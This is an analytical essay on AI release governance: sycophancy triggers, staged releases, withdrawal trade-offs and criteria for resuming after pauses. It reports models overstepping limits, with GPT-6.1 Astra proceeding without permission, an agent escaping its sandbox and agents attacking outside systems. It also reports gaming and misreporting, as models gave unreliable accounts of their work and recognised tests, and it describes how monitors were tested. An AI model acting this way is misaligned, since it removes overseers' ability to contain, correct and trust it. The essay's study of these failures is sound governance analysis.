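The 6% sycophancy trigger suits the sample size. If the true rate stays at 4%, a weekly sample will exceed 6% by chance less than once in 10,000 weeks. If the rate doubles to 8%, the first sample will almost certainly exceed the limit. Without this calculation, a developer may set a trigger that goes off every month, which staff will learn to ignore, or one that never goes off.

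The entry on dissent lets a later reviewer see that the approver took the tester's worry seriously, and it keeps the tester from remembering that worry as stronger than it was. The expiry date matters most for slow harms. A model would otherwise stay in service until somebody made a case against it, but when the date arrives, somebody has to make a case for keeping it, using evidence that did not exist at launch.

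### Evidence to match the role

The amount of evidence the record should contain depends on the product's purpose. In October 2026 Li and colleagues proposed that developers of products meant for recurring personal advice or companionship should have evidence about sustained use, in proportion to the role the product offers. A tool for a single task would need much less. Developers would also state whom they studied, for how long, and with which settings, since turning on memory can change how the same model behaves over many conversations.

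The main objection is that such studies are expensive and would delay useful products. Li and colleagues reply that they do not demand proof that there are no long-term harms, and that developers can try reversible safeguards while better evidence accumulates.

The proposal is harder to apply to a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which people may confide in even if its developer advertises it for office work. Ziosi and colleagues argue more generally that risk managers have to look beyond the uses a developer intends. A fairer rule would base the evidence requirement on how people actually use the product, and raise it when that use changes.

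### Releasing in stages and taking a model back

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. The first stage has to last as long as the harm takes to appear. Suppose a model will eventually have 100 million users and causes one extra case of harm per 10,000 people after six months. If the developer widens access every two weeks, everyone will have the model before the first case appears, and about 10,000 people will be harmed. If 1% of users get it six months early, about 100 will be harmed before the developer sees the problem. A million users are enough to detect a doubling in the rate of harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000, provided the developer can find out who was harmed. But the other 99 million wait half a year for a model that may be safe, and by then the developer will have newer models.

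A developer can also limit what the model does or who may use it. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI suggests restricting dangerous future models to controlled settings or trusted users, or releasing only the tools and technologies that the AI has developed.

These measures help because the developer can still change its mind. It can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) it has published. Even a model it can switch off becomes harder to withdraw as people build their work and habits around it. Withdrawal is worthwhile if:

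h × T > W

Here h is the extra harm per month compared with the replacement, T is the number of months the model would otherwise stay in service, and W is the harm done by withdrawing it. Suppose h is 3 units and T is 10 months, so keeping the model does 30 units of extra harm. If withdrawing it would do 5 units of harm in the first month and 40 after a year, the same evidence justifies withdrawing the model early but not late, and evidence of slow harm arrives late.

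A developer can keep W low by announcing an end date at launch, which OpenAI did not do with GPT-4o. The developer can also let users move their saved history to another model and run the old and new models side by side for a few months.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

In a 2 May 2025 post on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block launches if proxy measurements or qualitative signals raised concerns, even when A/B tests looked good. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release that October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

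*OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (Digital Trends) reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at keeping within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily. Anthropic had faced the same trade-off when it released the more usable version of Mythos 5.

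The decision fits the promise, because OpenAI gave up a more capable model on the basis of tests, before any customer was harmed. But it was an easier case than the one OpenAI had described. In April 2025 the numbers looked good but a few testers were uneasy, whereas in September 2026 the test results were bad. OpenAI was also facing investigations and lawsuits, and had just paused the training of its most capable models. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have made the same choice under less pressure.

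Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause, keep the same base model for later versions, and reward the right behaviour in further training. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. The new model's safety card leaves it unclear whether the plan worked. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol more often failed to mention obstacles they had met when reporting on their work. OpenAI said it was still investigating why. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes its good results harder to trust.

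Leaving out an obstacle is less serious than misreporting an action, so GPT-6.2 may well have been more honest than GPT-6.1. OpenAI does not appear to have published the pass mark that GPT-6.1 missed, so a reviewer can't check whether GPT-6.2 met it.

### What should end a pause?

The same problem arises when a developer pauses a model and then brings it back. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model got round its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Weeks later OpenAI restored limited access under a new monitoring system. Staff had tested the system by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything the monitor missed to be low severity.

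In August a critic objected that OpenAI had never published the standard it used to decide this was enough. OpenAI's rule for the "Critical" level has the same gap. It halts development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a "Critical standard", but it doesn't define that standard. The critic had searched several developers' frameworks and related research, and found numbers for the capabilities that force a company to act but hardly any for what would let it resume. The main exception was protection against model theft.

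The day after its July disclosure, OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test in which it had deliberately left these safeguards off. A useful standard would therefore cover both where the safeguards must run and how well they must work. For example, OpenAI could have required the monitor to catch 190 of 200 planted attempts, including kinds its designers had not seen, and to cover every run that might be able to reach the internet. If publishing the details would help people evade the monitor, the company could give them to an outside reviewer before the test.

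OpenAI ended its autumn pause in training after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Someone could at least check that condition. But the agent whose escape led to the pause was also supposed to be offline. It found a gap in the network restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitor raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. A good condition for resuming would include a test of the network restrictions and a limit on how long staff may take to respond to an alarm.

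### The dispute over iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing systems in steps and learning from how people use them. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI argues that powerful AI will arrive through a series of gradually better systems, so the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Real use reveals dangers that theory and laboratory tests miss, and gradual releases give society time to adapt. The GPT-4o update supports this argument, because in three days the public exposed a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed.

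OpenAI contrasted this approach with its handling of GPT-2 in 2019, when it at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse. It said it had treated the model with "outsized caution relative to its apparent power".

Miles Brundage, who worked on that release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected that the company had deployed GPT-2 iteratively, releasing it in steps and sharing what it learned at each one. He thought the new account implied that OpenAI should keep releasing models unless it had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" (Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). When harms are slow, a developer who applied that burden of proof would release the model in nearly every case, because the evidence is always weak on the day of the decision.

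Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would always be similar enough for this to work. Slow harms add to the problem, because a developer may not learn about the harm one model caused until it has released several more.

Robinson's objection is more general. He helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He wrote in an Atlantic essay that relying on fixes after release "guarantees periodic failures", and that "the time for trial and error is over". According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wants AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also wants new science that can show models will make safe choices when unobserved, before anyone builds much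 more capable ones. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra partly supports OpenAI's reply. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that nuclear power and aviation, the industries Robinson holds up as models, also learned much of what they know from disasters. Robinson's argument is strongest for failures that nobody could recover from. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligent AI, takes this argument furthest in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which argues that if there is a decent chance of human extinction, uncertainty is a reason to wait until someone knows how to avoid it.

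For harms that people can recover from, the benefit lost by waiting matters more. Suppose a new assistant would bring users 2 units of benefit a week, so that a six-month delay would lose them 52 units. Suppose also that the assistant has a 5% chance of having a fault that would slowly do 1,000 units of harm, and that the delay would let the developer find and fix four-fifths of such faults. Waiting would then prevent 0.05 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 40 units of expected harm, which is less than the 52 units of benefit lost. But if most of the danger comes from one feature, such as memory that persists between conversations, the developer could release everything else and test that feature on volunteers first. This might give up only 0.5 units of benefit a week, or 13 over six months, and prevent nearly as much harm.

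The argument about release dates also leaves out some of the worst incidents of 2026, which happened during developers' own tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Claude models broke into four organisations' systems. Delaying a public launch would not have prevented these incidents, so a developer that accepts Robinson's case for more caution has to apply it to the decision to start a test.
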